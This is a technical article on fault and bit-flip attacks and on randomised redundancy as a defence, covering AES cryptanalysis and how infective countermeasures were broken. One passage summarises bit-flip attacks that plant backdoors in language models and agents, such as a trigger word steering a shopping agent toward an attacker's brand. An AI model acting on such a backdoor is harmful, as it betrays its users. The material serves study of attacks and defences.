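# Randomised redundancy against fault and bit-flip attackers who know the defence

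## What are fault attacks, and what does it mean to know a defence?

In a fault attack, an attacker deliberately disturbs a device's computation or memory, either to learn a secret it holds or to change its output. The classic targets are smart cards and other chips that encrypt data. The attacker makes the chip miscalculate, and the wrong result reveals part of the key. More recently, researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks, whose learned numbers (their weights) stay in ordinary memory while the network runs. A bit-flip attack changes a few of those stored bits so that the network gives wrong answers.

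Defenders in both fields have used similar defences. A cipher chip can repeat its computation and randomise when each repetition runs, and a neural network can answer each input from a randomly chosen point along its layers. It is harder for a defence to withstand an attacker who has read its full description than to withstand the attacks that existed when it appeared. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the description leaves out.

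### How attackers cause faults

*Fault-based Cryptanalysis on Block Ciphers* (Lomne, 2017) divides the main physical methods into those that act on the whole chip and those that act on a small part of it. Rowhammer, the usual method against neural networks, differs from both because it needs no equipment, only a program running on the same machine.

| Means | What happens in the hardware | What it can change |
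|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | The supply voltage jumps or drops for a very short time | The instruction or data in use at that moment, with little control over which bits |
| Clock glitch | One or more clock periods are too short, so registers store results before the logic has finished | The same, with the same lack of precision |
| Laser | Light turns into current in the silicon and disturbs transistors | A small area, such as one register or a few memory cells; the attacker must open the chip's package |
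| Electromagnetic pulse | A probe above the chip creates a field inside it | A local area, with the package still closed |
| Rowhammer | Repeated access to one row of memory drains charge from its neighbours | Single stored bits, but only in cells that happen to be weak |

A fault may alter data or the order of operations, for instance by making a card skip its PIN check. Lomne rates glitches as cheap to moderately expensive, and lasers and electromagnetic pulses as moderately to very expensive. Most of these methods also depend on precise timing. Chip designers therefore add random delays, dummy instructions or a jittery clock, so that the attacker cannot easily tell what the chip is doing when the pulse arrives. This concern with timing led to much of the randomised redundancy in cipher chips.

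Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in DRAM, the main memory of almost every computer. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Repeatedly opening and closing one row speeds up the leakage in the rows beside it, and a cell that loses enough charge before its next refresh changes its value. A program can therefore alter another program's data while accessing only its own memory.

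The problem is widespread. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the 2014 study that first described the effect in detail, reports such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from 2008 to 2014. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) recalls from his own group's work that a simple program without special privileges was enough to cause them. Smaller cells have since made chips more vulnerable, and in recent ones around 10,000 activations of a row can be enough. Manufacturers responded by adding protections inside the memory chips without publishing how they worked, but researchers reverse-engineered them.

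An attacker still cannot flip any bit at will. The weak cells differ from one module to the next, and a given cell tends to flip in only one direction. *TFL* (2026), an attack on language models, found 5,490,033 flippable bits when profiling its test machine, about half of them from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0. The attacker can change a target bit only if it is stored in one of these cells. Papers on bit-flip attacks therefore measure an attack's difficulty by the number of flips it needs, and they assume a flip budget, the number of bits an attacker can realistically change. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a limit of 24 from an earlier Rowhammer attack, and *TFL* allows 50.

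Those budgets date from a time when flips were scarcer, at least on graphics processors (GPUs), where most large networks run. *GPUHammer* (2025) found 8 flips on one NVIDIA A6000 and none on two other NVIDIA models. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models, including the A6000. The best attacks on the memory of ordinary processors reach about 550,000. To protect against flips, NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory, which repairs a single wrong bit in a small block of data and detects two. Lin and colleagues found 387 places where two bits flipped in one block and 2 places where three did. With error correction switched on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour and also gained control of the system. On these cards, attackers are now limited less by the number of flips than by the difficulty of getting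 one in exactly the right place.

### Why a wrong ciphertext can betray a key

AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data, works on 16 bytes at a time and in its common form has ten rounds. Each round scrambles the bytes and combines them with material derived from the key. The resulting ciphertext looks random, and nobody who sees only the ciphertext can practically recover the key.

Suppose an attacker can have a chip encrypt the same 16 bytes twice with AES, and a fault alters one byte just before the last mixing step of the second encryption. The attacker then has a correct ciphertext and a faulty one, and knows something about how they came to differ. The fault can change a byte in 255 ways, and there are 16 bytes, so the mixing step can produce at most 4,080 patterns of difference, out of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible for 16 bytes. These patterns do not depend on the key, so anyone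 with the public description of AES can list them.

To test a guess at two bytes of the last round's key, the attacker undoes the end of the cipher for both ciphertexts and checks whether the difference is on the list. The right guess always passes, but a wrong one usually fails because undoing the cipher's substitution step with the wrong key bytes turns the small, orderly error into something close to random. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, and only about one in 64 of the wrong ones passes. A second pair of ciphertexts rules out more of these. The attacker then extends the remaining guesses byte by byte until, in Lomne's account, only the correct key remains. Without the fault, the attacker would have no way to check a partial guess and would have to guess all 16 bytes at once.

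This method, differential fault analysis, dates from 1997 and works only if the attacker sees the faulty output. The obvious defence is to compute everything twice and release the result only if both copies agree. Infective countermeasures instead skip the comparison and let any disagreement between the copies scramble the output.

The glitch in this example is a transient fault. It spoils one encryption, and the next is correct unless the attacker causes another glitch. A persistent fault, which Lomne calls "permanent", stays in memory and affects every later run until something overwrites the corrupted data. Attacks on the weights of a neural network rely on persistent faults. The attacker flips the bits once, and the change affects everyone who uses that copy of the network.

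### Why a few flipped weights can matter

A modern network has millions or billions of weights, so losing a few at random usually makes no difference, but the damage depends on which bits change.

In the usual 32-bit format for fractional numbers, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the remaining digits. The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the example of a weight of 1.5, where flipping the sign bit gives −1.5 and flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 0.0000001. Flips in the exponent are the most dangerous. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.75 turns it into roughly 2.6 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which will swamp anything the network adds it to.

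Quantisation narrows that range. To save memory and time, engineers store each weight as a small integer, often of 8 bits, together with a scale that a whole group of weights shares. In the simplest version the real value is

*weight = scale × stored integer*

with the integer between −128 and 127. A flip of the lowest bit now moves the weight by one step and a flip of the highest bit by 128 steps, so that a stored 5 becomes −123. That is a large error for one weight, but it has a ceiling, and for this reason engineers widely regard quantised networks as sturdier against random memory errors.

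Neural networks turned out to be fragile against errors that an attacker chooses. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, tested an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 93,516,096 bits of weights. Flipping 13 chosen bits (the median of five trials) lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of pictures, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

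The difference came from progressive bit search. The attacker uses the network's gradients, which show how strongly its error responds to each weight, to find the most promising bits, and flips the one that raises the error most. The attacker then repeats the search on the damaged network, so each flip builds on the earlier ones. An error in an early layer feeds into every later layer, which is how 13 flips can spoil the whole computation. The attacker must know all the weights and have some test data. In 2019, Rowhammer was only a possible way to make the flips.

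Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) showed in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that an attacker can succeed without knowing the weights. For numerical stability, software keeps a few small groups of numbers in a "quantised" network at high precision. In ResNet-18, a single random flip in one of these groups lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a random flip among the 8-bit weights. Random errors look harmless mainly because they nearly always land among the 8-bit weights, which hold up to 99.8% of the bits in the image and audio networks tested. By targeting the high-precision numbers, Abumandour and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six such networks and four language models to chance or close to it. The attack worked both in simulation and on a real machine with Rowhammer, where every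 model's median accuracy ended within 2.2 points of chance.

All these attacks are untargeted, meaning they ruin accuracy in general, which an operator will probably notice. A targeted attack forces a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs without affecting the rest. The target may be one particular sample or any input that contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture or a word in a prompt, which makes the attack a backdoor. Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that receive the answer the attacker wants, alongside accuracy on everything else. Attacking a single sample can take very few bit flips. The Aegis paper, by Wang and colleagues, cites one attack that needs fewer than eight on average against ResNet-18.

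Language models have proved no safer. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) suppresses the marker that ends a model's answer. One to four bit flips made ten models of up to 16 billion parameters run on without stopping, and a single flip in Llama3-8B made its answer to every test prompt reach the maximum length. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) targets models that use tools to carry out tasks, in this case online shopping. For example, when a prompt contained the trigger word "sneakers", the model would recommend the attacker's preferred brand. Across six models, the attack succeeded on 92.6% to 99.2% of prompts containing a trigger.

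Both papers assume an attacker who can flip exactly the bits the search selects, but flips in real memory are less precise. Hammering also flips neighbouring bits that the attacker didn't choose, which can weaken a backdoor or reduce the accuracy the attacker meant to preserve. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) therefore builds the backdoor around the flips that a particular memory chip produces. On three ordinary DDR4 chips, the attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time, with accuracy on normal inputs above 83%. This shows that an attacker can plan for unwanted flips, but the networks were small image classifiers, so it is weak evidence about targeted attacks on large language models.

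### What a defence can hide

The rule about what a defender may assume goes back at least to 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm, and the third is that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Cryptographers now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. They usually combine it with the third, saying that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a small, replaceable secret.

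Kerckhoffs used the word "secret" for the material part of the system (its tables, code books and machines) and explicitly not for the key. He reasoned that too many people have to handle the equipment, and that the enemy may capture a copy in any battle. He wanted the army to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that its schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy. Under his principle, designers may still keep a design private, but they should not rely on it staying hidden.

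For randomised defences, a division into method and key is too coarse. Such a defence may hide three kinds of thing.

- **The mechanism** is the method itself, including its fixed settings: how many times the chip repeats a round, or how the network chooses among its exits. It is the same in every copy of the product, so one leak or one patient reverse engineer exposes them all.
- **A stored secret** belongs to a single device and lasts from run to run. An encryption key is one. A secret arrangement of weights in memory is another. The owner can replace it, but until that happens an attacker who has learned it once can keep using it.
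- **The fresh draw** consists of the random values that the device generates for one run and then throws away. Yesterday's values are of no help today, provided that the generator is unpredictable.

Suppose a warehouse has ten doors and one guard, who can watch only four of them a night. Each evening the guard chooses the four by drawing numbered balls from a bag. Drawing the balls is the mechanism. The alarm code, which stays the same all year, is a stored secret, and tonight's four numbers are the fresh draw. A burglar who has read the security handbook knows how the doors are chosen, but not which ones are watched tonight. The handbook still tells him that any given door is unwatched six nights in ten on average, and if a failed attempt has no consequences, he can try again tomorrow. He may also find a way in that doesn't use the doors. And if he can see through a window which way the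 guard walks, the draw is no longer secret, even if it is fair.

From here on, knowing a defence means knowing its mechanism but not the random choices it makes while running. An adaptive attacker has this knowledge and designs the attack around it. The Aegis paper, whose defence lets a network answer from a randomly chosen exit, makes the same distinction in its threat model. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence, including its algorithm and parameters, but can neither obtain nor guess the random numbers generated during operation.

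Kerckhoffs thought it essential that keys could be changed, but he also considered this a deceptive advantage, because an army in the middle of a long campaign could not be relied on to change them. He would therefore have had doubts about relying so heavily on a secret that changes all the time, but a chip with a good random number generator can change its secret at every run.

Published threat models differ on whether the attacker knows the stored secrets. An attacker of a cipher chip does not have the key, because the key is what they are trying to get. In most work on neural networks, the attacker knows every weight from the start, so an owner who wants a lasting secret has to add one, for example by secretly rearranging the weights in memory.

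## How do cryptographic devices randomise redundant computation?

Designers can duplicate a computation in space, by running two copies of the circuit side by side, or in time, by running one circuit twice, and then compare the results. *Combined Fault and Side-Channel Attack on Protected Implementations of AES* (Roche, Lomne and Khalfallah, 2011) describes two variants, in which a chip either repeats only the last rounds, because most known attacks disturb those, or decrypts its own ciphertext and checks that the result matches the original data.

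### Where duplication and comparison fail

Duplication doesn't help if both copies go wrong in the same way, because the two results then agree and the chip releases a faulty ciphertext. When the copies sit side by side, the attacker has to hit two places at once. Selmke, Heyszl and Sigl (2016) did this with two lasers in *Attack on DFA protected AES by Simultaneous Laser Fault Injections*. It was the only such experiment known to Baksi, Saha and Sarkar (2020), who reviewed infective countermeasures in *To infect or not to infect*.

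When one circuit does the work twice, the attacker needs only one source of faults but has to produce the same error both times. Real equipment makes this easier because it causes some errors much more often than others. Patranabis, Chakraborty and colleagues used that bias in *A Biased Fault Attack on the Time Redundancy Countermeasure for AES* to carry out the first practical fault attack on this kind of duplication. Roche and colleagues glitched the clock of a programmable chip and estimated that they got the same error about half the time, which gives a rough idea of how repeatable faults can be.

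An attacker can also target the comparison itself, which often depends on one bit, such as the flag a processor sets when a subtraction gives zero. Flipping that bit gives the attacker the faulty ciphertext. Koukoulis (2016), in *Dual laser fault injection*, attacked a commercial 32-bit chip this way, with one laser aimed at the security function and another at the AES encryption. Checking twice makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall, in *Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds* (2012), cite an experiment in which three faults defeated two checks. They also point out that the check helps an attacker trying to put the same fault into both copies. The chip outputs nothing after a failed attempt, so an attacker who receives a wrong ciphertext knows that the attempt worked.

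Infective countermeasures remove this target. Yen and Joye proposed the idea in 2000 for RSA signatures, and others later adapted it to ciphers such as AES. In *Fault Analysis of Infective AES Computations*, Battistello and Giraud (2013) list the advantages as having no comparison to attack and only one path through the program. But such a defence can be much slower.

### Why a fixed defence is not enough

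The operation XOR, written ⊕, compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Two equal strings give zero, and adding the same string twice with XOR cancels out. If *S* and *S′* are the results of the two copies, their difference is

*Δ = S ⊕ S′*

and Δ is zero exactly when the copies agree. The simplest infective countermeasure passes Δ through a fixed function that turns zero into zero, and adds the outcome to the ciphertext. A fault-free run is unaffected, and a faulty one gets extra errors on top of the original one.

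Lomne, Roche and Thillard (2012) argued in *On the Need of Randomness in Fault Attack Countermeasures* that no fixed infection function can work. A fixed function changes the list of difference patterns that differential fault analysis depends on, but an attacker who knows the function can calculate the new list as easily as the old one.

Moving the infection step doesn't prevent the attack. If the infection comes early in the last rounds, the attacker can cause the fault after it, and if it comes late, the usual analysis still works with some changes. In the hardest case for the attacker that Lomne and colleagues considered, the attacker had to guess five key bytes at once instead of four. That multiplies the number of guesses by 256, but the attack remains practical.

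Their case against fixed detection schemes is different because it needs an attacker who also measures the chip's power consumption. Such measurements can reveal the data a chip is handling, so designers mask the data by combining each intermediate value with random bits, which are removed at the end. To check whether two masked results agree, however, the chip has to cancel the masks. This leaves Δ, which affects the power consumption at that moment, so the attacker still learns how the faulty ciphertext differed from the correct one even if the chip withholds it. Roche and colleagues proposed a masked comparison in 2011 to prevent such leaks, but two of the same researchers showed a year later that it leaked Δ too.

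From this, Lomne and colleagues concluded that an attacker can defeat any deterministic detection or infection scheme. Baksi and colleagues observe that this conclusion rests on a case study of AES, not a formal proof, but they give a more general reason why infection needs randomness. An infective chip always releases an output, so after a fault that output must be statistically independent of the key, which only randomness can achieve. A detecting chip can return the same error message every time. Detection therefore needs randomness only against attackers who can observe the chip while it runs, whereas infection needs it against anyone who can cause a fault and read the output.

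### Multiplying the difference by a random mask

The repair that Lomne and colleagues proposed is to draw a fresh random string *M* for each run and release

*S ⊕ (M · Δ)*

The dot is multiplication in a finite field, a number system in which multiplying two 128-bit strings gives another 128-bit string and you can divide by anything except zero. If the copies agree, Δ is zero and so is the product, whatever *M* is. If they differ, each choice of *M* gives a different product. The smallest field that shows this has four elements, usually written 0 to 3, where multiplying a difference of 2 by 1, 2 or 3 gives 2, 3 or 1. With 128 bits there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible products, all equally likely, so an attacker who knows the whole design, and even the fault, still cannot work out what the chip added to the output.

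The chip must not use 0 or 1 for *M*, because it would then release one of the two copies unchanged, and that copy might be the faulty one. Multiplying Δ by 0 adds nothing, so the chip would release *S*. Multiplying by 1 adds Δ itself, so the chip would release *S ⊕ S ⊕ S′*, which equals *S′*.

The order of the calculation also matters, because Δ must never appear by itself where a power measurement could pick it up. The chip starts with the two masked results, *S ⊕ M₁* and *S′ ⊕ M₂*. It multiplies each by *M* and XORs the products, which gives *M · (Δ ⊕ M₁ ⊕ M₂)*. Separately, it calculates *M · (M₁ ⊕ M₂)*. These two values differ by *M · Δ*. An infective chip adds first one and then the other to its result. A detecting chip compares them, and the comparison can leak only the randomised product *M · Δ*.

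In their summary of known attacks, Lomne and colleagues list a second fault on the comparison as a threat to the detecting version but not to the infective one. Identical faults in both copies are a problem for either version. They make Δ zero, so the random mask multiplies zero, as in a fault-free run. Baksi and colleagues leave this case open for infective countermeasures in general, but suggest that the two copies could encode their data differently, so that the same physical disturbance would not affect both in the same way.

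The multiplication is slow and takes up a lot of chip area. On an 8-bit processor, Baksi and colleagues found that one multiplication took 2.28 times as many clock cycles as an entire unprotected AES encryption, and the masked calculation needs three. On an older programmable chip, the circuit for one multiplication took up more than four times the area of the AES circuit. They had not optimised their code, so a careful engineer could presumably reduce these figures. Lomne and colleagues had expected the overhead to be a problem and offered a lighter version with sixteen separate one-byte multiplications. Others broke that version within about a year, but the full-width version was still unbroken in 2020.

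### Mixing cipher, redundant and dummy rounds

Gierlichs and colleagues took a different approach in the same year, comparing the copies after every round and randomising when each round runs. Designers were already adding dummy rounds to make a chip's timing unpredictable, but a fault in an ordinary dummy round doesn't affect the ciphertext. If the output is correct after a fault, the attacker can infer that the fault probably hit a dummy. In the new scheme, a fault in a dummy round also corrupts the output.

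This works because of a special pair of values, β and *k₀*, chosen so that

*RoundFunction(β, k₀) = β*

where the round function is one ordinary round of the cipher and *k₀* takes the place of a round key. A dummy round applied to β therefore returns β, unless something disturbs it. For AES such pairs are easy to find, since each round adds its key by XOR at the very end. The chip picks β at random, runs the round without a key, and sets *k₀* to the XOR of the result and β.

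The chip keeps three working states. The cipher state and the redundant state both start as the plaintext, and the dummy state starts as β. It also keeps a saved copy of each for comparison. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random bit. If it is 0, the next round is a dummy round. If it is 1, the chip does the next useful round. Useful rounds come in pairs, with the redundant round before the cipher round that repeats the same work.
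2. Run the round on the state it belongs to.
3. Save the result for comparison. If a dummy round has already picked up an error, add that error to the saved copy.
4. After a cipher round, XOR the saved cipher and redundant results and pass the difference through a nonlinear function *N*. Add the outcome to both the cipher state and the dummy state. After any other round, add nothing.

Once all the useful rounds are finished, the chip runs one compulsory dummy round. It adds the result and β to the cipher state and releases that state as the ciphertext. (The algorithm as printed in 2012 starts its counter at the wrong number and leaves out this last β. The steps above follow the description by Baksi and colleagues, which corrects both.)

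The function *N* must map zero to zero, so that it adds nothing while the copies agree. It should also be nonlinear, which makes it harder for an attacker to work back from the infected output to the fault. The substitution step of AES is unsuitable because it maps a zero byte to a nonzero one. Gierlichs and colleagues suggest inverting each byte in the finite field of 256 elements and leaving zero as it is.

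A two-round cipher shows how this works. Suppose the random bits are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, so the order is dummy, redundant, cipher, dummy, redundant, cipher. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be the correct results of the first and second rounds, so *X₂* is also the correct ciphertext. The right-hand column shows what happens if a fault changes the result of the first cipher round by *f*.

| Round | Without a fault | With a fault *f* in the first cipher round |
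|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Dummy state stays β | The same |
| Redundant, round 1 | Redundant state becomes *X₁* | The same |
| Cipher, round 1 | Cipher state becomes *X₁*. The copies agree, so *N* gives 0 | Cipher state becomes *X₁ ⊕ f*. The copies differ, so the chip adds *s = N(f)* to the cipher and dummy states |
| Dummy | Dummy state stays β | The round turns β ⊕ *s* into β ⊕ *t* |
| Redundant, round 2 | Redundant state becomes *X₂* | Redundant state becomes *X₂*, but its saved copy is *X₂ ⊕ t* |
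| Cipher, round 2 | Cipher state becomes *X₂*. The copies agree again | Cipher state becomes *X₂ ⊕ u*. The copies differ by *u*, so the chip adds *v = N(u)* to the cipher and dummy states |
| Compulsory dummy | Output is *X₂ ⊕ β ⊕ β = X₂* | Output is *X₂ ⊕ u ⊕ v ⊕ w* |

Here *t* is the error in the dummy state after its second round, *u* is the error in the cipher state after its second round, and *w* is what the last dummy round adds. Two errors may occasionally cancel, but in general the original fault now affects the output in three ways: through a cipher round, through *N*, and through the dummy state. The redundant state stays correct to the end, but the chip never outputs it.

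The output is also wrong if the fault hits the first redundant round instead. The cipher state is then correct, but the chip can't determine which copy is faulty. It computes a difference of *f* and adds *N(f)* to the correct copy. An attacker who receives a faulty ciphertext therefore can't easily tell which kind of round the fault hit.

A fault in the second dummy round puts the same error into both of the saved copies that follow. The error cancels when the chip compares them, so the cipher state is still correct after its last useful round. Only the compulsory dummy round at the end brings the error into the output. That round also protects against an attacker who forces every random bit to 1, which would remove all the other dummy rounds.

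### What the designers left public and what they randomised

The cipher, the steps above, the function *N* and the rule for choosing β and *k₀* are public. The random bits and the values chosen for β and *k₀* are secret. The random bits hide when the chip does its useful work, and β hides the values that go through the dummy rounds.

The random bits hide only the number and position of the dummy rounds other than the compulsory one. An attacker who has read the paper still knows that each redundant round comes before its cipher round, and that the last cipher round comes immediately before the compulsory dummy round. If the bits are fair, the six-round order in the example has a 1 in 64 chance of occurring.

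Baksi and colleagues doubt that the random order adds any protection against differential fault analysis. They think an infective countermeasure should work even if the attacker hits the intended round every time, so their modified version runs the rounds in a fixed order and randomises only β. That seems the sounder basis for a defence, because an attacker who can repeat an experiment will eventually hit the right round by chance, even though a random order increases the number of attempts needed for each useful fault.

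β can be a stored secret or a fresh random value, depending on how often the chip replaces it. Gierlichs and colleagues allow a fixed pair but warn that all dummy rounds would then carry out the same calculation, which an attacker could recognise from power measurements. They recommend basing how often the pair is replaced on the expected attacker. Baksi and colleagues describe a chip that chooses a new pair for every encryption. Even then, a dummy round stands out because its input and output are equal. Gierlichs and colleagues therefore also describe a version with more overhead, in which the dummy round turns β into a different random value and the chip corrects for this afterwards.

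Gierlichs and colleagues do rely on the attacker's ignorance in one part of their argument. Identical faults in a redundant round and its matching cipher round would cancel, as in any duplicated design. They reply that this is very hard to achieve in "an unknown implementation with random dummy rounds", and that the chip always releases a ciphertext, so the attacker cannot tell which attempts have worked. The random dummy rounds and the lack of feedback still hinder an attacker who knows the design, but under Kerckhoffs's principle a defender should not count on the implementation being unknown.

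### What the scheme costs and what its designers claimed

Gierlichs and colleagues counted the operations and memory their defence adds to a chip that already uses dummy rounds. Making those rounds spread faults requires one stored constant and two XORs per round. Adding the redundant copy requires four more blocks of memory and one extra round at the end, plus four XORs, four simple logic operations and one use of *N* in every round. These additions are small, but the count excludes the redundant and dummy rounds themselves, which account for most of the work. Fully protecting AES takes 20 useful rounds. With fair bits, the chip also runs 20 dummy rounds on average, plus the compulsory one, for about 41 rounds instead of ten. The designers expected engineers to reduce that number by duplicating only the rounds near the beginning and end of the cipher, and by choosing bits that produce fewer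 dummy rounds.

For comparison, the fixed-order version by Baksi and colleagues took 2.9 to 3.7 times as many clock cycles as unprotected AES, depending on the processor and the number of dummy rounds at the end. Those figures don't include the cycles needed to generate random numbers.

To support their security claim, Gierlichs and colleagues analysed the scheme against what they considered the strongest differential attack on AES, which starts from a one-byte fault before the last mixing step. The error spreads to four bytes, and the differences in those bytes are in fixed proportions. This gives the attacker four equations linking the correct ciphertext, the faulty one and four bytes of the last round key. Without a defence, the equations cut the possible values of those four key bytes from about 4.3 billion to 256.

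With the defence, each equation contains an additional unknown byte, which combines the output of *N* with the result of the last dummy round. The designers count 2<sup>48</sup> solutions to these equations, far more than the 2<sup>32</sup> possible values of four key bytes, so the attacker cannot rule out any of those values. Gierlichs and colleagues make a similar argument for DES, the older standard cipher that banks were still using.

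The count is valid only if the additional bytes are unknown. But *N* is a public function of the fault, and β affects the output only through the dummy rounds. When a fault occurs in the last cipher round, a single dummy round has to hide it. The designers treated the result as an arbitrary unknown without proving that one round is enough. Battistello and Giraud broke the scheme the following year.

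## How were the first randomised schemes broken once published?

In August 2013, about a year after the two randomised schemes appeared, Battistello and Giraud published the first attacks on both and concluded that the schemes' security analyses were incomplete. By their count, researchers had already broken four infective schemes for RSA published between 2001 and 2010. Battistello and Giraud ended their talk by asking whether infective countermeasures had a future.

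Over the next seven years, other researchers extended one of the breaks and repaired the scheme. The repair was then proved secure under a condition, attacked where that condition fails, and finally disputed as not being infective at all. Most of the attacks were simulated, and none required the attacker to predict a random value.

### A mask drawn from too few values

Only the lighter version of the masking scheme, which uses sixteen one-byte multiplications, was broken. Lomne and colleagues had expected it to be as secure as the full-width version, provided the sixteen random multipliers were independent of each other.

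The chip again has to avoid the multipliers 0 and 1, which would release one of the two copies unchanged, so 254 of a byte's 256 values remain. If an attacker can repeatedly cause the same error while the chip encrypts the same data, the difference Δ stays constant and only the multiplier changes. As Baksi and colleagues explain, the output byte eventually takes every possible value except two. One is the correct byte, which the attacker knows from a run without a fault. The other is the faulty byte, which the scheme was meant to hide.

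The precaution against bad multipliers reveals the secret. The multipliers were independent, as the designers required, but each came from a set so small that an attacker could observe every value in it. If all 254 values are equally likely, this takes about 1,550 faulty encryptions on average. The same attack would take around 2<sup>128</sup> against the full-width mask, which is why that version resists it.

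Battistello and Giraud tested their attack in simulation. The attacker doesn't need to know the error but must be able to repeat it exactly. On a real chip, some attempts would cause a different error, which would gradually fill in the two gaps, so the attacker would probably need more data than in the simulation.

Keeping the scheme secret would have done little, because anyone who collected enough faulty outputs could see that two values never occurred, even without knowing the rule about multipliers. The attack used the range of the multipliers, so it worked even though each multiplier was unpredictable.

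### Why the last dummy round did not hide the error

The attack on the random-round scheme depends on how AES moves data. AES arranges its 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid. An ordinary round replaces each byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows sideways by different amounts (the top row stays in place), mixes the four bytes of each column, and adds the round key. The last round omits the mixing.

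Suppose a fault changes one byte just before the last cipher round. That round doesn't mix bytes, so the resulting error, *e*, stays within one byte. The two copies now differ, so the chip adds *N(e)* to both the cipher state and the dummy state. *N* works on each byte separately, so the addition affects only the byte at the error's position in each state. The cipher state is now wrong by *e ⊕ N(e)* in that byte and correct everywhere else.

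The compulsory dummy round comes next and should hide this. But it is an ordinary round, so it shifts the disturbed byte of the dummy state into a different column before mixing it. When the chip adds the dummy state to the cipher state, the scrambling falls on four bytes that were correct and misses the one that was wrong. For an error in the second row, the difference between the correct and the faulty ciphertext can look like this:

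| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | scrambled | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | scrambled | *e ⊕ N(e)* |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | scrambled | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | scrambled | 0 |

Since *N* is public, *e ⊕ N(e)* narrows the error to two possible values, and ordinary differential fault analysis can proceed from there. Gierlichs and colleagues had assumed that an unknown byte from the dummy round would hide every error, but nothing unknown hides the one byte this attack needs.

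The second structural cause is that the last cipher round always comes immediately before the compulsory dummy round. If several dummy rounds followed it, the disturbance in the dummy state would spread over the whole square. The fixed position also removes most of the benefit of the random order, because the target is always next to last, however many dummy rounds come earlier. An attacker who measures power consumption can check afterwards whether a fault hit that round.

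The attack, which was also simulated, takes 36 faults, three for each of the 12 bytes in the lower rows. The remaining four key bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to try them all. The attacker must control both the position of the faulty byte and the error.

Hiding the design would have helped more here than with the mask, because an attacker who doesn't know *N* can't work back from *e ⊕ N(e)* to *e*. But the telltale pattern is visible in the ciphertexts, and *N* is the same in every copy of the product, so secrecy would have lasted only until somebody extracted *N* from one chip. The random value β had no influence on the faulty byte, so the attack didn't need to recover it.

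### The wider break of 2014

Tupsamudre, Bisht and Mukhopadhyay (2014), in *Destroying Fault Invariant with Randomization*, showed that an attacker can remove the dummy round's scrambling from a faulty byte in the top row. That row had seemed to be an exception because it doesn't shift, so the scrambling does fall on the faulty byte.

The chip finishes by adding β, and β is also what the dummy round returns when nothing has gone wrong. If *s* is the error in the dummy state, the scrambling is therefore the difference between two runs of the same round:

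*RoundFunction(β ⊕ s, k₀) ⊕ RoundFunction(β, k₀)*

The secret *k₀* occurs in both halves and cancels. β affects only the substitution step, where it contributes to a single unknown byte *y*. The mixing step always turns *y* into *2y*, *y*, *y* and *3y* down the column. Three of these four bytes contain nothing else, so the attacker can read *y* from them and subtract *2y* from the fourth. The relation between β and *k₀* that keeps a dummy round harmless in a fault-free run also lets the attacker remove the round's scrambling.

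This result let Tupsamudre and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who changes one byte at random without controlling its position or new value. The fault hits one round earlier, before the last mixing step. Gierlichs and colleagues had counted 2<sup>48</sup> solutions for this case.

The extra bytes are closely related, but they were counted as free unknowns. Seven unknown values determine everything the compulsory dummy round adds to the ciphertext. With the four errors, that makes eleven unknowns, and the attacker can see sixteen bytes. Once the scrambling is removed, each error has two possible values, giving 16 combinations. Each combination leaves 1,036 candidates for four key bytes, or about 16,600 in total out of 4.3 billion. A second pair of correct and faulty ciphertexts reduces these to at most two. Eight pairs are enough to recover all 16 bytes of the last round key.

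The figure of eight assumes that the chip runs no dummy rounds except the compulsory one. Random dummy rounds make the attack harder because the target is no longer always next to last, and other rounds may slip in behind it. Tupsamudre and colleagues count the initial key addition of AES as a round, which gives 22 useful rounds. If the chip adds *d* random dummy rounds, their formula for the chance that a fault at the usual position hits the right round simplifies to

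*P = 420 / ((21 + d)(20 + d))*

This is 1 without random dummy rounds, 0.45 with ten and 0.26 with twenty. In simulations with up to 30 dummy rounds, the attack needed at most a few hundred faulty encryptions on average. The attacker aims at the same place every time, without trying to find out where the dummy rounds fell, and accepts that most attempts will miss.

Lengthening the random order therefore reduces the attacker's chance of a hit only slowly. Getting that chance down to one in a million would take more than 20,000 dummy rounds per encryption. A random mask scales far better, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible masks.

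### A repair and a proof with a condition

Tupsamudre and colleagues listed two flaws in the 2012 scheme besides the two structural causes above. The scheme used the same value to infect the faulty byte and the others, and the strength of the infection depended on which round the fault hit.

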